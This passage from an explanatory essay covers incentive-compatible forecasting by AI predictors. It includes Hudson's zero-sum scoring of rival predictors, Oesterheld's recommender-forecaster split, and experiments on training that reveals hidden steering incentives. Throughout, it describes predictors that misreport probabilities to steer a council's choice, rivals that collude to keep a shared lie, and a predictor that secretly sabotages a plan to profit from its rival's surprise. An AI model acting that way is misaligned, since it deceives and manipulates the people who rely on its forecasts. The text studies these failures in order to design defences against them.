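An expert may care about the decision even if nobody offers a reward. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) gives the example of a company's strategy chief who asks the head of a division to estimate demand for a new product. The division head has a reason to exaggerate demand, because the division would gain influence if the company developed the product.

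Demand doesn't depend on the company's decision, so every forecast in this model gets tested. The same would be true if the council asked an adviser how likely the coming winters are to be very wet. Suppose the council will build plan A if the answer is at least 0.5, and the adviser, who believes the probability is 0.4, would privately gain 0.1 from the construction work. Under the quadratic rule, answering 0.5 instead of 0.4 lowers the adviser's expected score by only 0.01, so the adviser gains by lying.

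Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*. The council pays an ordinary proper score but deducts 0.1 if it builds plan A, so the adviser gains nothing by changing the decision. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for such an expert has this form, a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The principal doesn't have to reveal in advance how it will decide, as long as the expert trusts it to make the right deduction afterwards. The principal may have to pay more overall, though, because an expert who expects to lose money can refuse to take part.

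The principal must also know how much the expert stands to gain. If the principal knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. Under the quadratic rule with δ = 0.005, for example, the expert loses overall by misreporting a probability by more than 0.1. Smaller misreports do limited harm, because they change the decision only when the true probability is close to the threshold, where the principal is nearly indifferent between its options.

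Boutilier reasonably assumes that a strategy chief has a rough idea of what a division head wants. But if an AI had picked up goals of its own in training, its developers might have no idea what to deduct from its reward.

### Whether paying by results requires specifying values

Rewarding the predictor by how well things turn out requires someone to say how good each result is. Hudson objects that this brings back the problem of specifying human values, which scoring for accuracy avoids. Hudson argues that anyone who could write down the right utility function could train an AI to maximise it directly and wouldn't need a predictor.

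Oesterheld replies that nobody has to write one down. The predictor can give full forecasts for both plans, the council can choose between them however it likes, and years later it only has to rate the one outcome that occurred. Hudson prefers to score competing predictors for accuracy, which requires no such rating but still leaves the council to compare probability distributions over everything that might happen. Oesterheld thinks this comparison is much harder and gives predictors more opportunity to find plans whose forecasts merely look good.

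Oesterheld is right that the council doesn't need a complete utility function in advance. But it does need to rate outcomes on a consistent numerical scale, whereas choosing between two forecasts only requires knowing which it prefers. Keeping the final choice also protects the council less than it seems to. If the council would choose one plan beforehand but give another a higher rating afterwards, the predictor has an incentive to distort its forecasts so that the council picks the second plan. Over thousands of training decisions, the ratings would in effect specify values by example, much as ratings do in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

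To make forecasts less unwieldy, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) propose in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* that the predictor report only the distinctions that matter to the decision. In their example, a firm is deciding whether to replace its software, and the new version might exceed its target, meet it, fail slightly or fail badly. The predictor can merge the two good outcomes without changing the firm's choice. If it also merges the two failures, the firm wrongly switches because it can no longer see the higher risk of a serious failure.

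They prove that no reward scheme can strictly motivate a single predictor to supply the right summary for every principal. Sometimes a forecast with no detail is enough, so the scheme must give it the top score. But then the predictor can also get the top score with that forecast when the detail matters. Oesterheld's objection therefore still applies to a single predictor, although two predictors scored jointly can be motivated to supply the right summary.

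Hudson also objects that a plan may change the principal's values or its ability to report them honestly. A plan that drove its critics out of the city would leave a council that rated it highly, and a predictor rewarded according to that rating would have an incentive to favour the plan. Waiting to see how things turn out doesn't help, because it gives the plan more time to affect the people who will judge it.

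*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses a related danger, that an adviser's report sways whoever judges the result. Let *L* be the gap between the highest and lowest payment, and let ε be the most by which the report, or a bias in the judge, can shift the probability of a verdict. The advantage of honesty over a lie then shrinks by at most 2*L*ε. With one free share, honesty about plans A and B earns 0.25 more than the lie and *L* is 1, so honesty still earns more if ε is below 0.125.

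If the adviser also has an outside interest in the decision worth *D*, honesty is safe when *D* + 2ε is less than 0.25. Multiplying the payments by ten makes *D* less important but doesn't help with ε, because the gain from swaying the judge also grows tenfold. Della Penna recommends basing the verdict on evidence that the adviser cannot influence, such as hidden tests or later audits. The council might use sealed river gauges. But a plan that changes the judges would still be a problem, because the council can judge the results only after carrying out the plan.

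Accuracy scoring also gives the predictor an incentive to tamper with the verdict, though the incentive can be much weaker. If plan A has an even chance of success, a predictor that could shift the probability of a success verdict by ten percentage points and adjust its forecast to match would gain an expected 0.01 under the quadratic rule. With a free share, it would gain an expected 0.1 and would always push towards a verdict of success.

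Hudson also points out that forecasts are useful for more than choosing a plan. The council needs to know how many households must move. A share in the result gives a lone predictor no strict incentive to report that number, unless the council can rely on a known margin between the plans. Oesterheld suggests splitting the job between an adviser paid by results and a forecaster scored for accuracy on the recommended plan. The council would then get its forecast, but would still have to rate the result to pay the adviser.

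## Setting two predictors against each other

With a second predictor, the council can get a full forecast without anyone having to rate the result. In Hudson's mechanism, two AI systems each forecast the results of plans A and B. The council builds one plan, waits for the outcome, and rewards each predictor according to how much more accurate it was than the other. This is *zero-sum scoring*, because whatever one predictor gains, the other loses.

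### The score and the decision rule

Let *s* be a strictly proper scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, such as the logarithmic rule. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two predictors' forecasts for the plan that the city builds. Then

reward of predictor 1 = *s*(*p*₁, outcome) − *s*(*p*₂, outcome),

and predictor 2 gets the same amount with the sign reversed. If there are more than two predictors, each one's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others.

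A lone predictor has an incentive to steer the council toward plan B, because its outcome is easier to predict. Two honest predictors would each have an expected logarithmic score of −0.562 on plan B and −0.693 on plan A. Each is rewarded for the difference between its score and the other's, which is zero under either plan, so neither gains by steering the council toward the easier one. Making the future harder to predict wouldn't help either predictor, since it would lower both scores equally.

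The mechanism also needs a rule for disagreements. For each plan, the council believes the more favourable of the two forecasts, then builds the plan that looks best. An early version of Hudson's paper calls this an *optimistic* decision rule. The table shows how the rule works when both predictors honestly report 0.25 for plan B.

| Predictor 1's forecast for A | Predictor 2's forecast for A | Plan built | Predictor 1's expected reward | Predictor 2's expected reward |
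|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | A | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | B | 0 | 0 |

In the last row both predictors tell the lie that worked for a lone predictor, and the city gets the worse plan. But if either one switched to 0.5, the council would build plan A, and that predictor would expect to gain 0.223 from the other.

### Why honesty wins

Hudson's main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. It concerns *equilibria*, which are sets of reports that no predictor could improve on by changing its own report alone. With two or more predictors, honest reporting is always an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the council takes the action it would take if it knew the truth, and it gets an honest forecast for that action. For the two plans, the proof goes as follows:

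1. In equilibrium, every predictor expects a reward of exactly zero. A predictor that is honest about both plans can't expect less than zero, because no rival can expect a better score than the truth gets. The rewards add up to zero, so if nobody is below zero, nobody is above it.
2. No forecast makes a plan look better than plan A really is. Suppose one predictor gave plan B a 0.6 chance of success. The council would build B, and the other predictor could report the true 0.25 without changing that. It would expect to gain 0.253, which contradicts step 1.
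3. No forecast makes plan A look worse than it is. If one predictor reported 0.2 for A, the other could report 0.5. Nothing looks better than 0.5, by step 2, so the city would build A and the honest predictor would expect to gain 0.223. This again contradicts step 1.

So both predictors must report 0.5 for plan A, and the city builds it. The scoring rule still treats success and failure alike, which is impossible with a single predictor if the council always takes the action that looks best.

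Hudson also gives a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that gives a single number scores best by reporting exactly 70%. The unit then withholds the care, so the actual risk is 90%, and 70% is the closest forecast that doesn't trigger the care. Asking a lone predictor for two forecasts doesn't help, because it scores best by reporting 90% without the care and an even higher risk with it. Suppose instead that two competing predictors both falsely reported a 95% risk with the care. If either switched to 20%, the unit would give the care, and the predictor that switched would expect to gain about 1.9 under the logarithmic rule.

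### Why the council has to believe the better forecast

A cautious council might believe the worse forecast for each plan. If both predictors falsely report 0.2 for plan A and one then switches to 0.5, the council still goes by the 0.2 and builds plan B, and both rewards stay at zero. Neither predictor benefits from keeping or dropping the lie, so it can last indefinitely. Either predictor could also veto any plan by forecasting that it would burst a dam, and nobody would ever test the forecast.

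Believing the more optimistic forecast removes this veto, but the council may find it hard to keep its promise to do so. If one predictor exaggerates plan B's chances to 0.6, the council has to build plan B even if it suspects the exaggeration. The predictor loses reward for exaggerating, but the city still gets the worse flood defences. Hudson acknowledges that a principal who hears two conflicting forecasts may be unwilling to ignore one of them.

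With exactly two predictors, the council can average the forecasts instead. This works if its preferences satisfy the *independence axiom*, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. Anyone who maximises expected value satisfies it. If both predictors report 0.2 for plan A and one switches to 0.5, the average rises to 0.35. This is higher than plan B's 0.25, so the council chooses plan A and the predictor that switched still benefits.

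Averaging can fail in a larger group because one honest predictor may not outweigh the rest. Suppose six predictors all report 0 for plan A and 0.25 for plan B. Even if one changed its forecasts to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages would be 0.17 for A and 0.21 for B, and the city would still build B. Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups of them can change their reports together, since all but one could then gain by making the last one lose. More simply, the council could pick one predictor at random and follow its forecasts. A predictor that abandons a shared lie then has some chance of being followed, and so rewarded for telling the truth.

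Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with the theorem's guarantee must have the zero-sum form, except that it can add to each predictor's reward an amount that depends only on its rivals' forecasts, which the predictor can't influence. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create such an incentive for honesty by accident.

### Forecasts for the rejected plan

The predictors still have no strict incentive to be right about plan B, which nobody builds. But if one predictor's forecast for B is too far off, the other can outscore it by getting B built. Suppose one predictor gives plan B a 0.05 chance. The other could claim slightly more than 0.5, which would get B built. Its own forecast would be far off, but the first predictor's would score worse. Under the logarithmic rule, this threat keeps the forecasts for plan B between about 0.08 and 0.5. The quadratic rule penalizes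 extreme mistakes less, so it permits anything from 0 to 0.5.

The limits are tighter for a plan that is nearly as good as the best. If plan B's true chance were 0.48, the quadratic rule would keep forecasts for it between 0.46 and 0.50. A council could therefore learn roughly how close the runner-up came, but much less about how bad a poor plan is.

In theory, the council can get honest forecasts for every plan by always choosing one on which the predictors disagree, but this rule is too fragile to use. It works in theory because, if both predictors gave the same false forecast for a plan, each would have an incentive to change its own, since the disagreement would get the plan built and the forecasts tested. If the predictors agree on every plan, the council chooses the best-looking one as usual. But if one predictor gave 0.25 for plan B and the other gave 0.2501, the city would have to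 build plan B. Hudson points out that even slight errors or noise would make the choice unrelated to the council's preferences.

A small amount of randomness is more practical. With a lone predictor, every action must have some chance of being chosen, including the terrible ones. With two competing predictors, the council can restrict its lottery to the actions it would be willing to risk if it knew the truth. Hudson proves that the forecasts for all of these will be honest, and that each action will have the same chance as if the council knew the truth, provided that the council believes the better forecast and its lottery meets three conditions:

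- A more favourable forecast for an action never removes that action from the lottery.
- A less favourable forecast for an action never removes a different action.
- If an action has no chance of being chosen, changes to its forecast that leave it with no chance don't affect the others.

A predictor can no longer keep plan A out of the lottery by falsely claiming that it would burst a dam, because the rival can tell the truth about A, get it back in, and win if the city builds it. The council also doesn't need to know the exact odds of the lottery, because the scoring rule doesn't divide by them.

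But the incentive is weak for unlikely actions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the council chooses plan B, and both predictors report 0.1 for it when the true probability is 0.25. A predictor that switched to 0.25 would gain only about 0.0009 on average. A perfectly calculating predictor would still switch, but a developer would need many examples to train a model on such a small difference.

Honest forecasts for actions nobody takes would matter most if developers trained an AI agent on feedback about predicted results. If the predictions were biased towards predictable actions, the training would produce an agent that prefers those actions over ones people want.

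### Searching through many actions

If the council spells out every detail that a plan leaves open, so that the predictors can't influence those details, it could end up with thousands of candidate actions. Hudson proves that the council can find its favourite among *n* actions with about log₂ *n* comparisons, so 1,024 versions of the flood plans would take about ten.

The council first splits the versions in half. For each half, it asks both predictors what will happen if it continues the search only within that half. It keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats the process until one version is left.

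This works because the predictors can reason backwards from the last round. In that round, the council compares two single actions, and by the main theorem it picks the better one. The honest forecast for a pair is therefore the forecast for its better member. By the same reasoning, the honest forecast for any larger set is the forecast for the best action in it. Predictors also have no incentive to distort their forecasts in an early round to change which questions come later, because their expected reward in every later round is zero.

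The council can shorten the search further by first asking a predictor which action the council will end up choosing, then comparing that action with all the others as a group. If the prediction is right, one comparison confirms it. The answer to the first question needs an ordinary accuracy score instead of a zero-sum one.

Real predictors would make mistakes, and an early mistake could be serious. If a bad forecast for the first half makes the council discard it, the council loses 512 versions at once, possibly including the best. The council has less to read, but the predictors' task is harder because they must also forecast how the council will choose in later rounds.

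### A test with small neural networks

Hudson tested the mechanism in a simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences believed the better forecast for each action, then chose an action at random, favouring those that looked best.

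Developers train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each of its internal settings would change its score. The calculation usually ignores the effect of a forecast on the choice of action. Hudson deliberately included it, so that training would directly reward steering, and compared three methods:

- In the first, a single predictor trained for accuracy with no protection against steering.
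- In the second, the predictor competed with a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts.
- In the third, two slightly different forecasts from the same network competed. Hudson produced them by *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of the network's units.

Without protection, the predictor became the most accurate of the three about the actions the principal took, because it steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving at about the same time. In both zero-sum versions, accuracy and the principal's results kept improving, and both ended up significantly better than without protection.

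Hudson's explanation is that the lies reinforced themselves. As the forecast for an action became less accurate, the predictor stood to lose more if the principal took that action, so training pushed the predictor to make the action look even worse. Training also discouraged any correction that would make the principal more likely to choose the action.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to steer the principal's choice and tried to train it to stop. One method was to leave the effect on that choice out of the training calculation. Competing against an identical copy had almost the same result. That makes sense because the difference between two identical scores is zero for every action, so the predictor gains nothing by changing the choice. The dropout version removed more of the manipulation, and faster, which gave the principal better results.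 Its advantage over leaving out the effect was statistically significant, but its advantage over the identical copy was not. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate predictor an incentive to get its action chosen.

The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic rule, compared more than two forecasts, or first trained the predictor on historical data. They also held when the principal chose only among actions with above-median expected value. This last check matters because every action in the main experiment had some chance of being chosen, so even a single predictor got some feedback on all of them.

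This is good evidence that the mathematics carries over to an actual training process. But a forecast over eight labelled outcomes gives a model no way to persuade anyone, and a formula made the decisions. The steering also came from a term Hudson put into the training calculation, not from a model that had worked out for itself how its forecasts would affect people. Hudson suggests testing more complex environments, especially ones with real data.

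### Predictors that know different things

The theorem depends on the predictors having the same beliefs. Suppose the second predictor knows nothing about rivers and gives every plan a 0.5 chance of success. Its logarithmic score is −0.693 whatever happens, so subtracting it from the first predictor's score doesn't change the first predictor's incentives. If the council averages the forecasts, an honest first predictor gets plan A built and expects a reward of zero. If it instead reports 0.2 for A, the averages become 0.35 for A and 0.375 for B, so the city builds plan B and the first predictor expects a reward of 0.131.

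Believing the more favourable forecast doesn't solve this. If the ignorant predictor gives plan B a 0.55 chance, the council believes it and builds B. The informed predictor's expected gain from its rival's mistake is 0.186, so it has no incentive to stop the council from building B. It could get plan A chosen only by giving it a chance above 0.55, and would then lose a little accuracy and all of that gain. In general, a predictor gains by steering the council towards the plan its rival understands worst.

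A predictor with private information also has to consider why the council chose a plan. If the city builds plan B because the rival predicted a good result, the rival may know something favourable about B. The first predictor's best report for B would account for this, and would therefore differ from what it believes about the plan. The engineers' private report on the river banks distorted forecasts in the same way.

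In *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, a progress report on the research funding site Manifund, Hudson wrote that private information was the one problem the project had hoped to solve and hadn't. In the simulated environment, it didn't matter whether the predictors had different information. But after working on the theory extensively, Hudson thought a general solution probably doesn't exist without unrealistic assumptions.

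A related result in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) suggests that the difficulty is real. The paper analyses a contest between a decision-maker and an adviser, such as a government and an opposition. One of them knows everything the other knows and more. In each round both name an option, but the public sees only the result of the decision-maker's choice. Each contestant wants only to be judged the better informed, and the public judges them by an average score over many rounds.

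Some scoring formula identifies the better-informed contestant if both choose at the same time, but no formula does so in general if one responds to the other's choice. When there are only two options, no formula can both identify the better-informed contestant and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and a coin toss would already achieve half. A decision-maker who is trying to win the contest may therefore choose quite badly.

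Babichenko's contestants announce choices, not probabilities, and one of them makes the decision, so the result doesn't apply directly to the council's predictors. But it does show that a contest can reveal who knows more while harming the decisions it was supposed to improve. Competing forecasters are easier to judge when people observe every outcome they forecast.

### Copies of one model

The most natural way to give two predictors the same information is to use the same model twice. Hudson's dropout method does this, which avoids training a second model, but copies make the same mistakes. If the model wrongly gives plan A a 0.2 chance of success, both copies will honestly report 0.2, and neither will have any reason to correct the other. Two models from different developers would be more likely to catch each other's errors, but they would also have different beliefs, which the theorem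 doesn't allow.

Copies might also fail to compete. If both give the same false forecast, one gains by switching to an honest forecast only if the other keeps lying. A copy that expects the other to match its forecast will expect a reward of zero whatever it reports, so it has no incentive to be honest. The theorem assumes that each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, as an agent would if it judged its options only by what they cause. During training, developers can arrange this by freezing one copy while they adjust the other. Nobody knows how to ensure that a more capable model will reason this way about its copy after training.

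### Collusion and sabotage

Two predictors that care only about their rewards can't both gain by colluding, because the rewards always add up to zero. But they might share some other interest. Suppose both would privately gain an amount *D* if the city built plan B. If both report 0.2 for plan A, each gets *D* from the decision and zero from the score. One that switched to the truth would gain 0.223 but lose *D*. If *D* is larger than 0.223, neither gains by switching, and they can maintain the lie without communicating. Even a smaller *D* can make lying worthwhile. Once *D* is above about 0.131, a single predictor gains by claiming slightly more than 0.5 for plan B, because the council then builds B and the exaggeration lowers the predictor's expected score by only about 0.131. The council could multiply the scores by ten, which would make the penalty for lying ten times as large, but it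 would have to guess how large *D* might be.

The mechanism also assumes that the predictors can only forecast. Suppose one of them could secretly make plan A fail. It would report a zero chance of success for A, while its rival honestly reported 0.5. The council would believe the 0.5 and build plan A, and after the failure the saboteur would gain 0.693. It could gain just as much by secretly making the plan succeed and forecasting success. Zero-sum scoring rewards a predictor for causing outcomes that surprise its rival, whether or not they are good for the city.

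Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study this problem for human forecasters in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. They point out that a prediction market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They work out which proper scoring rules never reward actions that harm the principal. With *n* forecasters, using such a rule can cost the principal on the order of *n* times as much as a mechanism without this protection. The extra cost is not an obstacle if the forecasters are AI systems. But a rule that discourages harmful actions has to take into account which outcomes are harmful, and zero-sum scoring was meant to avoid the need to specify them. The practical defence is to make sure that the predictors can't act, which is easier for a model that only outputs probabilities than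 for one that also has tools.

### One AI to recommend and another to forecast

Oesterheld's alternative splits the job between a recommender rewarded for results and a forecaster scored on how accurately it predicts the outcome of the recommended plan. The recommendation is already settled, so the forecaster can't influence the choice and has no incentive to misreport.

This works even if the two systems have different beliefs, a considerable advantage over Hudson's mechanism. But it doesn't combine what they know. If only the forecaster knows that plan A's pumps are unreliable, the recommender will still choose plan A. The forecaster could share its knowledge by giving forecasts for both plans before the recommendation, but it could then influence the choice, so it would again have a reason to lie.

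The council also has to rate the result, and no rating can express its preferences if it would rather toss a coin than openly favour one side of the river. Zero-sum scoring can work for such a council if its preferences are consistent, because the council only has to say which forecast it prefers.

The choice between the two schemes therefore depends on which assumption is easier to meet. If the predictors are copies of one model and the results are hard to rate, zero-sum scoring looks better. If the predictors come from different developers and the council can easily tell a good result from a bad one, Oesterheld's scheme is simpler and its guarantee is more likely to hold.

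### Competing over what to report

Other researchers have taken up the idea to a limited extent. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls Hudson's approach a notable solution but says it relaxes the original problem by allowing several forecasters. The main extension so far comes from Hudson and colleagues, who use competition to decide how much detail a forecast should contain.

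Their *second opinion mechanism* has one predictor propose a summary, such as a short list of outcomes for the firm deciding whether to replace its software. A second predictor can repeat that summary or split its categories more finely. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ measure the simplicity of the two summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. If the finer summary doesn't change the firm's decision, the first predictor gets 2*S*₁ − *S*₂. If it does, the first predictor gets 2*S*₁ − *S*₂ − 4. The second predictor always gets the negative of what the first gets.

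Suppose simplicity is worth 0.8 for two categories, 0.7 for three and 0.6 for four. If the first predictor reports only "success" and "failure", the second can change the decision by separating minor failures from major ones, and the first gets 1.6 − 0.7 − 4 = −3.1. If the first predictor instead reports success, minor failure and major failure, no further split changes the decision. The second then does best by repeating those categories, and the first gets 0.7. The first predictor therefore simplifies as far as it can without hiding anything that would change the firm's decision.

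In another version, the first predictor can respond to the second with one more split. This version finds the simplest summary that leads to the right decision, which may leave out a great deal. In the software example, the summary contains no detail. The firm sees a tie and keeps its old software by default, which happens to be the right choice, but it learns nothing about the risks of either option.

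Hudson and colleagues also combine the second opinion mechanism with zero-sum scoring, so that the predictors compete over both the summary and the probabilities. They scale the accuracy score so that a lie always lowers a predictor's total score by more than a changed decision could raise it. The proof again assumes that both predictors have the same beliefs.

The researchers tested the summaries in two settings. In the first, a model chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show to a second network, the judge, which had to identify the digit. After training, the model revealed about 35 of the image's 784 pixels on average, and the judge was right more than 98.5% of the time. In the second, language models proposed tests to help a judge decide which of two computer programs was better without seeing the code. When the researchers just asked Claude Opus 5 for tests, it gave nearly 14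 on average. When they insisted on brevity, it gave just under two, but the tests were less useful. Describing the competitive mechanism and asking the model to maximise its score produced fewer tests and more accurate judgments than the ordinary prompts.

The researchers then trained eight open models with the mechanism's rewards, using the same model as proposer and judge. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less accurate. The smallest model failed to learn the task, and the most capable ones had little room to improve because they already did it well. These experiments used much more realistic systems than Hudson's first ones, but they tested whether a model leaves out the right details. No language model in them could raise its score by lying about an action that nobody would take.

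## Whether a trained predictor has a stake in the outcome

The reward schemes above assume a predictor that chooses its reports to get a high score. That describes a paid expert well enough. An AI predictor is a neural network that training has repeatedly adjusted towards better scores, but a network can score well without aiming at the score. If the council's predictor simply reports what it believes, it has no motive to talk down plan A, and the council may not need lotteries or rival predictors. Whether the council needs them depends largely on whether training would produce a system that chooses its forecasts for their effects.

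### What ordinary training rewards

Suppose the council leaves a little to chance and builds plan A with a probability *d* that rises with A's forecast. An honest predictor's expected logarithmic score is then

*d* × (−0.693) + (1 − *d*) × (−0.562).

More accurate forecasts raise a predictor's expected score on whichever plan the city builds. A lower forecast for plan A can also raise the score because it reduces *d*, and each percentage point of probability that moves from A to B adds about 0.0013 to the expected score.

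Ordinary training rewards only accuracy. After the city builds a plan, the training procedure compares the result with the forecast for that plan and adjusts the network to bring its forecasts closer to such results. The procedure takes the choice of plan as given, so it does not reward a lower *d*. Hudson's small networks learned to steer the choice because Hudson deliberately added a term for the forecast's effect on which plan is chosen.

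But ordinary training doesn't reliably correct a false prediction about plan A either. If the network happens to predict 0.2 for A, the city will mostly build plan B, so training will rarely have a result from A to compare with the 0.2.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. They call it *revealed* if a system with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour, and *hidden* otherwise. Under ordinary training, the incentive to steer the council is present but hidden. A developer could reveal it by changing the training procedure, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

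### How a predictor could learn to steer anyway

Hudson lists four ways a trained predictor could come to have a stake in the outcome: search inside the model, selection by something other than gradient descent (the usual training method, which works by small adjustments), generalisation from historical data, and new training methods that don't rely on such adjustments.

A model that searches would estimate the score of several possible reports and output the best one. A developer might build such a search deliberately, or training might produce it because searching helps with hard questions. Researchers call a learned search like this an *inner optimiser*. If its estimates include the council's reaction, it will estimate a better score for reporting 0.2 for plan A than for reporting 0.5. Hudson considers this the most likely source of steering and the most dangerous.

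Language models can already aim at a score that somebody describes to them, as Claude Opus 5 did in the experiments on competing summaries. This doesn't show whether a model trained only to predict would aim at a score without being asked.

Selection can favour steering even if no model searches for anything. Suppose a developer trains two versions of the predictor by ordinary means. One is honest, and the other has a quirk that makes it report 0.2 for plans like A. Each version then advises a hundred councils that face the choice between A and B. The honest version scores −0.693 every time. The other has a better average score unless more than 36 of the hundred plans its councils choose succeed, and each has only a 0.25 chance. If the developer keeps the version with the better record, the quirk survives with a probability above 99%. Customers who choose a forecasting service by its track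 record would favour the quirk in the same way.

Training on historical data seems safer, because a forecast can't change an event that is already over. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes this kind of training. A language model generates pairs of forecasts, each with its reasoning, and the researchers rank the forecasts in each pair by how close they are to the known outcome. If the event didn't happen, for example, a forecast of 5% ranks above one of 10%. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these rankings.

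On questions about past decisions, a model that reports its beliefs and a model that picks the highest-scoring report behave identically. Their behavior can differ only when someone asks about a decision that is still open, and by then the predictions may no longer be scored. In that case, the model would steer the decision only if training had made accuracy a goal that it pursues for its own sake. Good results on past questions can't rule this out. A developer could add simulated decisions to the training, with older AI models playing the council, but the model might learn to be honest only in decisions that look simulated.

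Reinforcement learning can expose a system to the incentive, even though it usually works by gradients. The system tries different outputs, and training makes those that received more reward more likely. If the system tries various forecasts on real councils and is rewarded for the accuracy of its forecast for the chosen plan, reports of 0.2 for plan A will receive more reward on average than reports of 0.5, so training will reinforce them whether or not the system understands why they work.

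How developers collect the scores therefore matters more than the scoring formula. If they score forecasts that people use to make decisions, they can reward the model for steering the outcome, either through reinforcement learning or by choosing which version to keep. Scoring forecasts of past events can't reward steering directly, but it doesn't settle what the model will do once people read its forecasts.

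### Experiments with small learners

Krueger and colleagues tested when training reveals a hidden incentive. In their simplest experiment, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its penalty is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

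The cheat reduces accuracy now but improves it later. Let σ² be the usual variance of the first number, and let the second have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected penalty of 1 + σ² per round. One that always predicts just above 0.5 for the second number has an expected penalty of about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the error on that number and removes all the error on the first. Cheating therefore lowers the long-run penalty whenever σ² is above 0.25.

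Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never cheated. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cheated. Each was still trained only to reduce its current error, but the procedure kept those that happened to have made their own future easier to predict.

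In a second experiment, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. Constant cooperation averages zero, and constant defection averages −0.5. The researchers set the algorithm to value only the current reward, which should have made the agent defect. With plain training, the agent again defected as intended, but with population-based training it often cooperated.

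This happened even when the procedure compared the learners after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the procedure also picks up a correlation between cooperation and high rewards, because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago. To check this, they tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no population and no value placed on future reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Training an agent to consider only the present can therefore fail even without an outer selection process.

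The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that if one learner invests in the future, another gets the benefit. It brought cheating close to the level seen with plain training in both experiments, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. It wouldn't help the council much, because a lie about plan A raises the predictor's score for that same decision, before anyone could move the predictor.

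Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles people will click. Showing someone an article increases their interest in its topic, and people who like what they see return more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra change in interests appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that less accurate recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not work in this simulation.

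The researchers built the feedback into the simulation, so the results don't measure how much real news services change their readers. But the experiments show that a selection step can turn a harmless learner into one that changes what it is supposed to predict, even if the performance measure stays the same.

### What is known about language models

Comparable tests on modern language models are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from models predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked language models how often they would show behaviours such as giving in when a user pushes back, and compared the answers with what the models did in nine evaluations. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour just as well,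 at 0.28.

Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was predicting. This change isn't evidence of steering, since fine-tuning often has side effects, and behaviour can change without becoming easier to predict. A model with poor self-knowledge might still be able to steer the council, because that would require predicting the council's behaviour rather than its own.

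In a direct test, researchers would give a model enough evidence to work out that plan A has a 0.5 chance of success and plan B a 0.25 chance. They would then compare its forecasts when it believes a council will act on them with its forecasts when it believes nobody will. They would need to avoid telling the model to maximise its score, because that would test whether it can steer the council's choice rather than whether training has made it inclined to.

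### Training a predictor to want nothing

Hudson's mechanism is meant to make it harmless that a predictor may want a high score. Bengio and colleagues instead aim to train a predictor that has no such desires. They proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in 2025 and published a formal safety argument for it in July 2026.

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported at LawZero's launch that the system would give probabilities instead of definite answers, estimate whether another AI agent's actions could cause harm, and block those that were too risky. The 2026 argument keeps this plan and is meant to show why training is unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals.

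In a non-technical overview of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (means to act). They want to build a system that is highly intelligent but has few affordances and no goals of its own.

People write to sell things, win arguments and avoid blame, and a model that learns to continue their text may learn to imitate these aims. Bengio and colleagues would therefore start by marking every record in the training data as either a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something a particular source said at a particular time.

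For example, a contractor's brochure might say that the pumps in plan A never fail. The data would record as fact only that the brochure contains this claim. The predictor would treat whether the pumps ever fail as a separate, unobserved variable and estimate its probability. A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved facts that could account for the records. For every claim in a source, the Explainer must include whether that claim is true as one of these facts. The council can then ask whether the pumps will fail, instead of what someone would write about them.

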